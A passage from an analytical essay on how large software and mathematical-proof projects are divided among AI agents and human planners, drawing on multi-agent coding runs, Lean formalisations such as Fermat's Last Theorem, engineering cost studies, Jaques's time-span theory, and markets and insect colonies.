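It isn't clear why agents working as equals succeeded in Carlini's project after stalling in Lin's. Carlini's agents used a newer model and claimed tasks one by one instead of waiting to lock a single file. The tests probably also made hard problems more difficult to avoid. Carlini's agents eventually had only difficult tests left, while Lin's could always find another small improvement to make to the browser.

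A better way of claiming tasks can prevent duplicated work. In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) gave coding agents a shared log for claiming tasks that needs no central server. The share of work that repeated a teammate's task fell from 78% to 0%, and useful output more than tripled. But claiming tasks can take up much of the agents' activity. In *Building SQLite with a small swarm*, Kyars (2026) had six agents write a simple database, and 84 of their 154 commits only claimed tasks, released them or cleaned up old claims. The agents also worked from design notes and a program outline that another agent had written before they started.

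Peer agents have more trouble with conflicting designs than with duplicated tasks. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), agents changed the same program in parallel without knowing about one another. When their changes complemented each other, the combined program worked 51% to 54% of the time, depending on the merge method. When the changes contradicted each other, it worked 10% to 16% of the time. Having a model reconcile the changes helped some open-weight models, but their best result for parallel work on contradictory changes was 28%, compared with 60% for a single hand-off from one agent to another.

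Warnings about conflicts may also reach agents too late. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) compares three arrangements in nine scripted scenarios. The agents succeeded in one scenario without coordination, in four when they received warnings about conflicts, and in all nine when a planner scheduled their tasks. When two agents worked at the same time, the warning arrived after they had made the conflicting changes. The planner avoided this by scheduling conflicting tasks at different times. It needed to know which tasks would conflict, but it didn't have to follow the project for months. Because the scenarios were scripted, the test doesn't show how well an AI planner would predict conflicts in a real project.

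Companies haven't settled on one approach. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes a product in which agents split up a task and coordinate on a shared message board, while a verifier checks their work.

### What people supplied

People did a good deal of the planning in all three projects. According to Willison, Lin's team divided the browser work into several streams, such as the code for page styles, and gave each its own planners and roughly 300 agents on a separate machine. Nobody could steer the agents during a run, but the team rewrote the instructions between runs. Agents told to implement the web standards spent their time on obscure features. Planners created only a few tasks when told to create "many tasks", but asking for 20 to 100 worked much better.

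Carlini put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment, and kept designing new tests in response to the agents' mistakes. According to the notes published with *Claude's C Compiler*, a person wrote test cases but never worked through the code with an agent. A critic quoted in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* (2026) objected that the project still needed an engineer to keep redesigning the tests and to find a way forward when all the agents were stuck on the same bug, and Carlini's own account supports this.

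The SQLite agents had the least help of this kind, since they received no tests. But they had a complete description of a program that already existed. The browser agents had copies of the web standards and images of how pages should look, and the compiler agents could compare their results with GCC's. SQLite, GCC and several browsers also have public source code, which the models had probably seen in training. Lattner is confident that they had seen the code of GCC and LLVM. The models may therefore have learned good ways to divide these programs from the original programmers' code.

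Even with a complete manual, the test measured only part of what a database has to do. As *Cursor Rewrites SQLite* (2026) points out, it checked the answers to queries but not whether the database recovers from a crash or handles complex simultaneous use. The version Cursor published, from the run with Opus 4.8 in both roles, also lacks the interface that C programs normally use to access SQLite.

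The water company has no such manual, and someone would have to find out about mid-month price rises before writing one. Lin expects "the right description of intent" to be the scarce resource in software engineering from now on. If so, agents could take over much of the dividing of a well-specified project, but people would still have to find out what it requires.

Both companies also have a commercial interest in these results. Anthropic released multi-agent tools in the same week as Carlini's account, as Ars Technica's *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler* (2026) notes. Cursor sells Composer, the worker in the cheapest SQLite run. In September it launched a product, described in Lindh's *Introducing Projects*, in which one coordinator delegates to thousands of agents. A commentator in *Cursor Agent Swarms* acknowledges that the conclusion about cheap workers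 favours Cursor, but takes it seriously because other developers had reached it independently.

The failures that Lin and Carlini describe are easier to trust because they don't help to sell anything. Both companies also published code, and two outside reviewers, Software Improvement Group and Lattner, examined it. Each found design weaknesses that would matter most to someone who had to keep changing the program for years.

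## Long proofs formalised by teams of AI agents

The tests that guided the compiler agents caught only some mistakes. Mathematics allows a stricter check. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language such as Lean, so that a program can check every step. A proof written for people leaves out steps that readers can fill in, but Lean accepts a theorem only if every step follows from its axioms or from other theorems.

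Formal proofs are also unusually easy to divide. A long human proof usually comes as a series of lemmas, and a proof that uses a lemma depends only on the lemma's statement. In Lean, an author can write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and carry on with later parts, as *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization* (2026) explains. Lean can therefore check that the pieces fit together before anyone has finished them.

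Lean can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements matched the mathematics they were meant to express.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* when *n* is greater than 2. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it over 11 days in August. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the final proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code, or roughly 440 lines per theorem. A team at Imperial College London, led by Kevin Buzzard, has been formalising the theorem since 2024 and has funding until 2029.

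Anthropic's first attempts failed. The agents made some early progress but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They also duplicated work, according to DAPLab, a laboratory at Columbia University. The failed attempts supplied only about 7% of the final proof's non-boilerplate lines. The agents succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of theorem statements and their dependencies.

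This is an uncontrolled before-and-after comparison. Anthropic doesn't say how long the earlier attempts lasted or whether they used the same model, and the successful run also had a new harness. Tianyi Peng, who started the project at Anthropic, also leads the Columbia group that built Prove2Me. Still, Lin's first browser agent had failed in much the same way as the earlier attempts.

### How Prove2Me divides a proof

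If several agents fill gaps in the same files, they interfere with one another, and Lean has to recheck every file that depends on a changed one. Prove2Me avoids this by storing each theorem's statement separately from its proof. Nobody can edit a published statement, so other agents can safely build on it.

An agent divides a theorem by writing a proof-sketch, which derives the theorem from other statements that may not yet be proved. Chen and colleagues give the example of the Sensitivity Conjecture, a result about many-dimensional cubes that Hao Huang proved in 2019. The sketch derives it from three main lemmas and a small supporting one. If Lean accepts the sketch, the theorem is true provided the four lemmas are. Agents can then prove the lemmas in any order, without loading the main theorem, and can divide any lemma in the same way. Once all the lemmas are proved, the platform marks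 the main theorem as proved.

A sketch is useless if one of its lemmas is false. During the work on the Sensitivity Conjecture, one agent's sketch relied on a false statement. A second agent disproved the statement, and the first added the missing condition. In the Fermat run, other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the ninth day, they found a false statement at 10:10 a.m., corrected it, and had proved the whole branch above it by 12:54 p.m. By contrast, the water company took seven months to discover that its meter part delivered the wrong thing.

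These reviews missed at least one error. On the last day, a reviewer approved a false lemma because it had argued that a certain case would work. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample before anyone had tried to prove the lemma.

Checking each theorem separately can also miss circular reasoning, because two theorems that rely on each other could both pass. Anthropic's team therefore recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single project. Two independent checking tools also accepted the result. Combining the parts took a couple of days, whereas the orchestrators in SwarmBench had a lot of trouble with this step.

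### Who planned the Fermat run

The only mathematics people wrote for the run was the one-line statement of the goal. The agents wrote, checked and proved all the other statements. Peng occasionally told them what to do first, for example "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon".

On Prove2Me, a human "captain" usually approves the main milestones before work starts. Chen and colleagues write that dividing a theorem into milestones still depends on human judgement. Anthropic doesn't say outright who wrote the first plan for Fermat's Last Theorem, but since the agents wrote the statements, they probably did most of the detailed planning.

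The agents followed an existing route to the theorem. Their proof follows Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's simplified version of Andrew Wiles's argument, and its opening follows a plan that the Imperial team had published. Anthropic says the graph of milestones "closely follows Wiles's original proof". The agents also adapted 106 files from the Imperial project and one other.

Within this route, the agents made many choices themselves. They proved several famous theorems only in the special cases they needed, and they sometimes chose between published arguments. For one of the deepest parts of the proof, they could have used either of two arguments by Barry Mazur, from 1977 and 1978. They followed the 1977 argument, but one agent worked this out only about five hours after they had finished that part, when a human reviewer's remark led it to reread the statements.

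The agents were also bad at predicting how long work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, but they finished it that evening. On the tenth day, a step they had expected to take weeks took two hours and 16 minutes. They also underestimated one lemma, allowing days for it before finding that it needed another theorem, which they expected to take months. These errors did little harm because there were usually other open statements to work on, but they could do more in a project where everyone has to wait for one step to be finished.

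The two-hour step is also weak evidence that staying with a project helps. The agent said it finished quickly mostly because a proof it had written two days earlier contained the hard part "in disguise". Prove2Me lets agents search descriptions of existing theorems, but an agent new to the project might not have recognised the connection.

On the seventh day, the number of proved theorems in Anthropic's chart briefly fell. Anthropic calls this "a rewiring of that dependency tree, not lost work". The chart counts only theorems that the final result depends on, so if the agents replace one argument with another, theorems used only in the old argument drop out of the count. The episode shows that the agents could revise the division halfway through, but Anthropic doesn't say which argument changed or why, so it's unclear how difficult the decision was. By the end, only about 800 of the 30,300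 theorems proved on the platform were outside the final tree.

### A textbook without a dependency graph

Two other large projects divided the work differently. The table compares them with the Fermat run.

| | Fermat's Last Theorem | Combinatorics textbook | Finite simple groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation | Anthropic | Meta | Axiom |
| Time | 11 days | 7 days | 24 days |
| Agents | Dozens | About 30,000, each for a short time | Dozens |
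| Lines of Lean | 13 million | 130,000 | 43.1 million |
| Main division of the work | Published proof, which agents divided further | Chapters and theorems of the book | Plan from Axiom's staff, which agents divided further |

*Automatic Textbook Formalization* (Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta's agents formalised a graduate textbook of more than 500 pages. The researchers first had one agent write out all the definitions and theorems of a short paper and supervise a separate agent for each proof. This method didn't work for texts much longer than a book chapter because the supervising agent could hold only a limited amount of text in its context.

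For the textbook, some agents translated a chapter's definitions and theorems, others proved the theorems, and reviewers had to approve every change. Agents reported problems in a shared folder. They completed all 340 of the book's main theorems and definitions for about $100,000.

But agents working on different chapters defined the same things separately. Three chapters each had their own definition of one type of list. Agents then wrote a shared version to replace them, which temporarily brought the number of definitions to four. One chapter kept its own definition to the end because by then 8,000 lines of code depended on it.

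A more complicated definition, of an operation called the Bender–Knuth involution, caused more serious trouble. It takes up five pages of the book, and the agents produced two versions, each wrong in a different way. They proved the lemmas that happened to be true for the wrong version, and left comments and counterexamples on the false ones without tracing the problem to the definition. Lean had exposed the error, but somebody still had to work out that it wasn't in the proofs.

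Nearly 4,700 agents stopped because another problem had to be solved first, and the system put their tasks back in the queue. Gloeckle and colleagues say a graph of dependencies would have saved much of this effort. Agents often wrote down the dependencies without being asked, but the software didn't use these notes.

The researchers interrupted the run a few times and had new agents write detailed reports on what was blocking each remaining theorem. These agents cleared out old problems, worked out the dependencies and suggested what to do next, and a larger share of the work succeeded afterwards. The researchers deliberately didn't study the mathematics themselves, although they sometimes told the agents to investigate a suspicious result. This is good evidence for the brief-planner version of the argument, because agents that joined partway through could read the project's files and improve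 the plan.

Chen and colleagues report that six agents on Prove2Me formalised a different textbook in 13 days and produced slightly more code than Meta's 30,000 agents. But the books differed and the Prove2Me agents used newer models, so the graph may explain only part of the improvement.

### When the published proof is wrong

The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at about 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) reports that Axiom's staff gave their agents an initial plan with 108 milestones from 139 papers and books.

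The agents found 34 places where they couldn't follow the published proof as written and had to change it significantly. The most serious was in the Unbalanced Group Theorem, on which much of the classification depends. *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅), describes how people and agents shared the repair. Agents found a counterexample to a claim in a 1986 paper. Axiom consulted Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, who had worked on the original classification, and the mathematicians devised a new approach based on a theory that Solomon had proposed in 1976. The agents then proved the new theorem that this approach required. People therefore did the high-level planning for this repair. The article also says that agents did much of the lower-level planning, dividing up hard arguments and passing missing prerequisites to other agents.

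Agents can also extract the plan from the literature. *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) describes FormaTheoria, which a team mostly from Tsinghua University built for an earlier attempt on the classification. The system started from the original publications, worked out which results depended on which, and kept a map that recorded both failed and successful approaches. Between January and August 2026 it formalised four major theorems, using a network of 30,298 statements with chains of dependencies up to 458 steps long. It ran independent tasks in parallel, made changes that could affect the whole project one at a time, and passed doubtful cases to people.

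### Definitions that later work can use

A proof can pass every check and still be hard to build on. Ilin and Nugent (2026) studied this in *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part*, using Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a result from geometry. They wrote the statement by hand and gave Claude Code a textbook proof to follow. In nine days, it produced a complete proof of about 5,000 lines. One of the two, a Lean expert, then reviewed the code as if it were a contribution to Mathlib, the main shared library of formal mathematics. Agents spent about two weeks responding to the review, and the same expert reviewed the result.

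The overall structure was right, but only one of the agent's 62 definitions was well made. Some gave a new name to something Mathlib could already express, which stopped Lean's automatic tools from recognising it. Others covered only the case the current proof required, although mathematicians would need the general version later. The definitions didn't noticeably improve after the review.

The agents did much better when the reviewer specified a change. When asked, they renamed files and generalised theorems, even if this meant rewriting a lot of code, but they found hardly any useful generalisations by themselves. When the reviewer asked for a proper set of basic results about cohomology, a central tool in the proof, the agents instead added a lemma every time a later proof needed one. The file grew to almost 800 lines, whereas a human designer would have looked for a few results that cover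 most uses.

Ilin and Nugent explain that the successful requests had clear tests for completion, while a good definition depends on what future users will need. Anticipating those needs takes the foresight that, according to the planner argument, a short-horizon system lacks. But the review covers one theorem and relies on one expert's judgement, and the agents had no sophisticated harness. Ilin and Nugent both contributed to Axiom's classification project.

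The Fermat proof has similar weaknesses, according to an assessment that Anthropic had Claude write two weeks after the run. About two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeat a statement from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. After an upgrade to newer versions of Lean and Mathlib, 19% of the proof files needed individual repairs. None of this makes the theorem less certain, because the goal was fixed in advance and poor intermediate definitions can't weaken it. A library has no single final goal to make up for poor definitions. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn that formalising everything badly would probably do lasting damage.

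Axiom has since reported a more encouraging result in *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*. Agents turned a 7,500-page reference work on geometry into a 16-million-line library, which Axiom says other projects can reuse. However, hundreds of mathematicians had spent two decades organising the reference work, giving every result a permanent label and links to everything it depends on. The agents started with its carefully chosen definitions as well as its proofs.

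### What the graph replaced

In the Fermat project, agents could use Prove2Me to look up which statements were still open and what depended on them, so they didn't have to remember the whole proof. Because Lean checked each proof, a mistake in one couldn't spread unnoticed to thousands of others. Together, the two tools reduced the need for a global view and for sustained execution.

The agents knew from the start which intermediate theorems would lead to Fermat's Last Theorem, because Wiles and others had already found a route that worked. Lean's checks could not have supplied this information. If an agent had proposed a different route, Lean could have confirmed that each proof sketch was valid, but a vital lemma might have remained unproved for years without anyone knowing whether it was false or just difficult.

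Wiles presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993, but two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap. He spent a year trying to repair it, partly with his former student Richard Taylor, and was close to giving up when he realised that an approach he had earlier discarded would work. This favours the view that new mathematics needs a planner with long-horizon competence, although good notes on the discarded approach might have helped someone else to see it. AI systems have also produced new mathematics, including work on the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic contrasts with the Fermat run. The Fermat run provides little evidence about how such discoveries are planned.

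It also doesn't show that agents with a short task horizon could have formalised the theorem. Anthropic used an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, one of the strongest available, and didn't test a weaker one on the same graph.

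## How much of a human project's work is planning

An engineer who spends a year building a billing system spends only part of that year planning. If the planning takes a few weeks, the planner might need a task horizon of weeks instead of a year. Organisations that run large engineering projects track their costs, and these figures give a rough idea of how much of the work is planning.

### From 5% to a third

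The closest category to planning in these figures is systems engineering, which includes analysing what the customer needs, designing the overall architecture, managing requirements and risks, and coordinating the technical work. *Understanding the Value of Systems Engineering* (Honour, 2004) reports data on 44 projects, mostly from members of a professional society for systems engineers. Systems engineering's share of the cost ranged from less than 1% to 26%, and most projects spent around 5%. *Why Systems Don't Measure Up*, also by Honour, gives a median share of 5.8% for one set of projects and 17.4% for another.

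Honour also describes a study of 45 teams developing technology products. The teams spent 14% of their time on "boundary management", such as negotiating with other groups and passing on information. The more successful teams did more boundary management, though only part of it was planning.

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, allowed much more time for planning. His rule of thumb in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) was to spend a third of a software schedule on planning, a sixth on writing code and half on testing. On a large project, planning takes a smaller share of the hours worked than of the schedule, because fewer people work on the project at the start. But for one engineer working alone, as in the billing project, the two shares are the same.

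| Measure | Share | Hours in a 2,000-hour project |
|---|---|---|
| Systems engineering, typical of the 44 projects | About 5% | 100 |
| Boundary management in product teams | 14% | 280 |
| Systems engineering, median of the higher set | 17.4% | 348 |
| Brooks's rule of thumb | One third | 667 |

### Whether more planning prevents overruns

These projects may have planned too little. Werner Gruhl of NASA compared spending on project definition, before development began, with later cost overruns on 32 of the agency's projects from the 1970s and 1980s. According to Honour, most spent less than 10% on definition and overran by well over 40%. Differences in early spending accounted for about half of the variation in overruns, and the trend levelled off once that spending reached around 15%. Mankins, in *The critical role of advanced technology investments*, reports a similar finding from NASA's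 budget office. In the first 30 years of the civil space programme, every project overran by at least 40% unless NASA had first spent at least 5% to 10% of the project's eventual budget on studies and technology.

Later research didn't confirm the pattern. The National Academies' *Findings and Recommendations from Primary References* lists three sources that found no discernible correlation between a project's cost performance and the share of its funds spent in Phase B, the later part of definition. Two of the three appear to report the same study. Gruhl also counted the earlier Phase A, so the comparison isn't exact. Six of the nine sources listed still recommended more time and money for early definition.

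Small samples of projects can easily give different results when a few projects cause most of the problems. According to GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2026), the Orion crew capsule alone accounts for almost three quarters of the cumulative overruns on NASA's major projects in development.

In Honour's 44 projects, overruns were lowest when systems engineering took 15% to 20% of the effort, although few projects spent that much. His later research, summarised in *Systems engineering return on investment*, puts the best share for a typical project at 14.4%. His slides show overruns falling from 53% to 3% as projects approach that share.

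In the 2004 study, Honour measured effort in a way that could produce this pattern even if systems engineering had no effect. He divided the cost of systems engineering by the project's actual total cost. If a project with a $10 million budget spends $1 million on systems engineering and stays within budget, the share is 10%. If a supplier goes bankrupt and the total cost doubles, the share falls to 5% because of the overrun. Honour then multiplied the share by the respondents' own ratings of the quality of the systems engineering, and people who have watched a project fail may give lower ratings. He acknowledges that most respondents probably believed in systems engineering already, and that this alone might explain much of the correlation. The respondents' ratings of whether projects had met their objectives showed no apparent correlation with effort.

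Two smaller comparisons have different weaknesses. Boeing built three similar fixtures at the same time for holding large aircraft parts. The most complex one, which had the most rigorous systems engineering, took less than half as long as the simplest. Complexity can't explain why it was faster, but Boeing might have given the hardest job to its best team. At IBM, five software projects that used new systems engineering methods cost 30% less per unit of software than three that didn't. But the five were mostly more recent, and the saving shrinks to 18% if the largest of them is excluded.

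The studies are therefore better evidence of how much planning people do than of how much they should do.

### From 2,000 hours to 15 minutes

If planning takes 5% of the work, the billing system needs 100 hours of it, or two and a half working weeks. A planner with a horizon of 100 hours could then direct a project twenty times as long. If the planning can itself be divided in the same proportion, the 100 hours need five hours of planning, and those five hours need 15 minutes. After three rounds of division, the top-level job is short enough for a system that is reliable for an hour.

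The larger planning's share of the work, the more rounds it takes to get the planning below an hour. At 14.4%, the planning for a 2,000-hour project takes 288 hours, then 41, then six, then 52 minutes. At a third, it takes seven rounds. Each round is another chance to divide the work badly, and someone has to combine the results each time.

The calculation also assumes that planning is as easy to divide as the rest of the work. Several people can easily divide a list of tariff rules, but what the meter part should deliver depends on all the rules.

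### Brooks and conceptual integrity

Brooks tried dividing up the planning of OS/360. The architecture manager had ten good people and said they could write the specifications in ten months, three more than the schedule allowed. Another manager had 150 people and promised to finish on time. Brooks gave the job to the larger group. That group took the extra three months anyway, and he estimated that the resulting lack of unity in the design added a year to debugging.

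Brooks called this unity "conceptual integrity" and considered it the most important quality of a system's design. He thought the design had to come from one person, or from a few people who agreed. Others could do the detailed work, but they shouldn't each add their own ideas about what the system was for.

Ten people writing specifications for ten months do about eight person-years of work, less than 0.2% of the 5,000 that Brooks estimated for all of OS/360. Specifications were only part of the planning, but even a tiny share of a project can take each planner most of a year. We therefore can't infer much about the horizon a planner needs from its share of the hours, unless someone can divide those hours without spoiling the design.

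Still, conceptual integrity may not require keeping the same people. Brooks's example was Reims Cathedral, where, by his account, eight generations of builders gave up some of their own ideas to preserve the original design. Those builders could see what their predecessors had built, but software designers need a written design. Dividing a program into modules that hide their details also reduces how much of it each newcomer has to learn. Brooks's experience is better evidence against having 150 planners at once than against having fifty in turn, if each is willing to follow the existing design.

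### Planning that lasts as long as the project

Honour points out that NASA's definition phase ends before most of the development begins, while systems engineering continues to the end. In a lecture, Davies recommends spending about 8% of a development budget on defining the project before settling on one option, and contrasts this with Honour's figure of 14% for systems engineering overall. The 8% is lower partly because it leaves out integration and testing.

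Some planning has to come late because projects don't go as expected. Honour cites research on 60 large engineering projects, including dams and power plants, and every one of the projects went through turbulent events. According to a source in the National Academies' list, spacecraft schedules tended to slip most, in percentage terms, after integration and testing had begun.

The billing project's 100 hours might therefore be two hours a week for fifty weeks. As with the Friday architects, whether that is one long task or fifty short ones depends on how much a newcomer can learn from the written record. Cost figures can't settle this because they show how much was spent on planning, not whether the same person had to do all of it.

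### Jaques's time-span of discretion

The psychoanalyst and management theorist Elliott Jaques thought that long work did need people with long horizons. He developed his theory at Glacier, a British metalworking company, while investigating what employees considered fair pay. strategy+business' *Elliott Jaques Levels With You* recounts how three shop stewards pointed out to him that pay periods got longer with rank, from hourly wages on the factory floor to annual salaries for executives. Jaques concluded that the level of a job depends on its longest assignment, which he called its time-span of discretion. He eventually divided jobs into levels, the first five of which are:

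| Level | Typical job | Time horizon | Fair pay, relative to level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shop-floor operator | 1 day to 3 months | 1 |
| 2 | First-line manager | 3 months to 1 year | 1.5 |
| 3 | Department head | 1 to 2 years | 3 |
| 4 | Plant manager | 2 to 5 years | 6 |
| 5 | Head of a large division | 5 to 10 years | 12 |

Jaques believed that people differ from birth in how far ahead they can work, and that this ability grows predictably with age. He thought each manager should be one level above the people they manage. On his theory, as in the planner argument, a company's workers with horizons of under three months can contribute to a ten-year project only if somebody above them has a ten-year horizon.

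Time-span measures how long it takes to find out whether someone has used good judgement. For example, a manager might expect a clerk to check 30 to 35 invoices a day. A clerk who checks only 28 or 29 a day will be noticeably behind after about two weeks, so the job has a time-span of about two weeks. For a manager with several tasks, Jaques used the target date of the longest one.

Several studies found that time-span correlates with pay and rank. Richardson (1971), in *Fair Pay and Work*, found a direct relationship between time-span and what employees at Honeywell considered fair pay. The GO Society, which promotes Jaques's ideas, describes a thesis that found correlations of 0.93 with rank and 0.96 with actual pay at two workplaces. But companies may simply give their longest assignments to senior people, so these correlations don't show that a junior employee would have done those assignments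 worse.

Gillian Stamp's research for the US Army is more relevant because it tried to predict careers. Stamp assessed lower and middle managers with a method based on Jaques's theory and followed them up 4 to 13 years later. GO Society's *RO-related research article from the U.S. Army Research Institute* reports predictive validities of 0.7 to 0.9, where 1 is perfect prediction. However, Zaccaro's *Models and Theories of Executive Leadership* (1996) notes that the assessment includes an interview about the longest time-spans in a person's past and present jobs, and that scoring it takes considerable judgement. The method may therefore have worked partly by identifying people whose employers had already given them long assignments.

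Laner, Grossman and Baker (1969), in *Measurement of Responsibility*, tried out Jaques's technique in factories near San Francisco. They accepted that time-span is related to how demanding a job is, but found the measurements unreliable. Equally competent analysts got different results for the same jobs, especially at lower levels. For managers, the result depended on the single longest task, which was easy to miss. Jaques had described a plant manager with tasks lasting two, three and five years, which involved planning, new equipment and extensions to the plant. Laner and colleagues found that the tasks of running a plant, the manager's main work, had time-spans of at most a year and a half. The planning was "small and intermittent" by comparison, so a manager might not mention it in an interview.

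Their criticism also weakens the case for the long-planner version. A five-year task may need only a few hours of the manager's attention each month. A long time-span requires foresight, because the results of the manager's decisions arrive late. But the manager need not work on the task continuously, and a successor with good notes might be able to take over in the third year.

### Learning from late results

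The manager must have learned that foresight somewhere, and Honour writes that systems engineers rely on rules of thumb that each learns by experiment over a career. The projects in one of his data sets took a median of 43 months to develop. At that rate, a planner who finishes each project before starting the next can complete about eleven in 40 years. Executives may get even fewer chances to learn. Laner and colleagues say that a vice-president's tasks can take five to seven years to complete one cycle, which allows six to eight cycles in a career.

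A planner may not learn much even from eleven results, because a late failure has many possible causes. Honour notes that experienced systems engineers have learned different rules of thumb and disagree about good practice. NASA analysts compared dozens of projects and still reached different conclusions about the value of early definition.

This makes good planners scarce, but a planner doesn't have to stay with the current project. Someone who has learned from eleven earlier systems could advise the water company in an afternoon. A planner can also learn from other people's projects, as the AI planner for web tasks did from records of successful runs. For longer projects, the records would have to connect late failures with the early decisions that caused them. A cost report might show that the billing system went over budget in the seventh month but leave out the deleted meter readings.

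### What a short planning phase still needs

When the planning phase is short, the planner has to work without mistakes for much less time than the whole project takes. If a planner gets each hour's work right 99% of the time, the chance of finishing without a mistake is 37% over 100 hours of planning, about 6% over 288 hours, and two in a billion over the full 2,000 hours of the project. An unchecked planner would probably still make a mistake, but 100 hours of work is little enough to check. Having two other people repeat all of it and compare the results would add 10% to the project's total hours.

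Planning requires foresight even when it takes little time. A planner might decide in a minute to pass along monthly totals, but the consequences appear in the seventh month. Checking the decision helps only if at least one of the checkers can foresee those consequences.

The planner still needs to understand the whole project, and has less time to do so. Spending 100 hours on planning gives the planner three minutes to think about each hour of the project. That may be plenty for someone who has planned a similar system before, or who can consult a good record of how the parts fit together. Anyone else would have to learn about the project first, which took the lidar designer months.

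## Markets, insect colonies and open-source software

All the projects in the cost studies had planners, but people and animals also carry out long tasks that nobody directs as a whole. Markets have supplied cities with food for centuries, and termites build nests that outlast the workers who started them. These are the natural examples for the no-planner version of the argument. How far they support it depends on how each system sets subtasks, passes on information and corrects mistakes.

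### Prices

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no central authority could make good use of an economy's knowledge, because that knowledge is scattered among millions of people. One person knows that a steamer is about to sail half empty, and another knows that a machine is standing idle. Statistics sent to the authority don't solve the problem, because they lump together things that differ in place or quality. The meter part's monthly totals had the same defect, since they combined the water a customer used before and after the 15th.

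Hayek's main example is tin. Suppose a mine closes, or someone finds a profitable new use for the metal. The price rises, and people who use tin try to use less. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too, and the change spreads through the economy. Most of these people never learn why tin became scarcer, because they only need to know how much more expensive it is relative to the alternatives.

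In a market, people choose their own subtasks using the information in prices. Mistakes get corrected because when one supplier fails to deliver, another can profit by stepping in. Hayek thought these adjustments went in the right direction but were never perfect.

However, markets involve plenty of planning. Hayek counted all decisions about how to use resources as planning, and he thought the political dispute was over whether one authority or many separate people should do it. Someone who builds a tin smelter still has to think years ahead. Markets are therefore good evidence that long work can go on without anyone having a global view, but not that it can go on without foresight.

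Prices also help only when somebody is willing to pay. In the first month of the billing project, nobody needed daily meter readings, so they would have sold for almost nothing in a market for data. A speculator might have bought them in case the company raised its prices mid-month, but that would have taken the same foresight the engineer lacked.

### Firms inside markets

If prices coordinate work so well, the existence of companies is puzzling. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, pointed out that workers usually move between departments because a manager ordered it, not because relative prices changed. He quoted the economist D. H. Robertson's description of firms as "islands of conscious power" in an ocean of unconscious cooperation.

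Coase's explanation was that using the market has a cost. Buyers have to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. A long contract saves some of this trouble, but the further ahead it runs, the harder it is for buyers to know what they will want, so they may prefer one that sets only general limits and lets them settle the details later. Employment contracts work this way, and Coase thought firms would probably not exist without uncertainty.

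The water company could offer 2,000 one-hour jobs to the lowest bidders only if it could describe each job in advance. It can't, because what happens in the seventh month will change what it needs, so it hires an engineer and decides the details as it goes. Coase's theory therefore predicts that people will use planners for the kind of work the planner argument is about. But it doesn't imply that any one planner needs a long horizon, because a manager who settles each detail as it comes up is replanning, and a firm can change managers.

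Coase also explained why one giant firm doesn't run everything. As a firm grows, organising each further transaction tends to cost more, and the person in charge makes more mistakes about where to use people and materials. The firm stops growing when organising another transaction internally would cost as much as buying on the market.

John Wentworth doubts that people can divide up intellectual problems in general, but he accepts that production lines and competitive markets with many interchangeable products are good ways to divide up production problems. Interchangeable products make it easy to replace a failed supplier. Tin from one mine, for example, is much like tin from another. But if the meter part fails, no other supplier has a spare that fits.

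### Nests built by local rules

Insects in a colony seem to work as if they were alone, yet together they build complicated nests. The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé proposed an explanation in 1959, which he called stigmergy. One insect's work changes the nest, and the changed nest prompts the next piece of work, by the same insect or another. Theraulaz and Bonabeau (1999), in *A Brief History of Stigmergy*, describe how termites build pillars this way:

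1. Workers drop pellets of soil at random. The pellets contain a pheromone, a chemical that attracts other workers.
2. Workers carrying pellets tend to add them where the pheromone is strongest.
3. Once a heap reaches a critical size, it attracts pellets quickly enough to grow into a pillar.
4. Neighbouring pillars compete for pellets, and the pheromone fades, which keeps the growth in check.

With too few termites, the pheromone disappears between visits and no pillars form. In 1977 Jean-Louis Deneubourg built a mathematical model of this process that produced evenly spaced pillars, although none of its rules specified their spacing.

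Paper wasps use a different kind of cue, the number of existing walls at a building site. They build a round comb of six-sided cells, and a new cell can share one, two or three walls with existing ones. In observed colonies, the probability of building was 0.057 at a site with two walls and 0.55 at a site with three. Theraulaz and Bonabeau simulated wasps with these probabilities, and the comb came out round, like a real one. It came out uneven, with several lobes, when the simulated wasps always built at both kinds of site.

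Wasps usually start a new row of cells at a site with two walls. The sites beside that first cell in the same row then have three walls, which makes wasps about ten times as likely to build there as to start another row. So they tend to finish one row before beginning the next, and the comb grows evenly without any wasp knowing what shape it should be.

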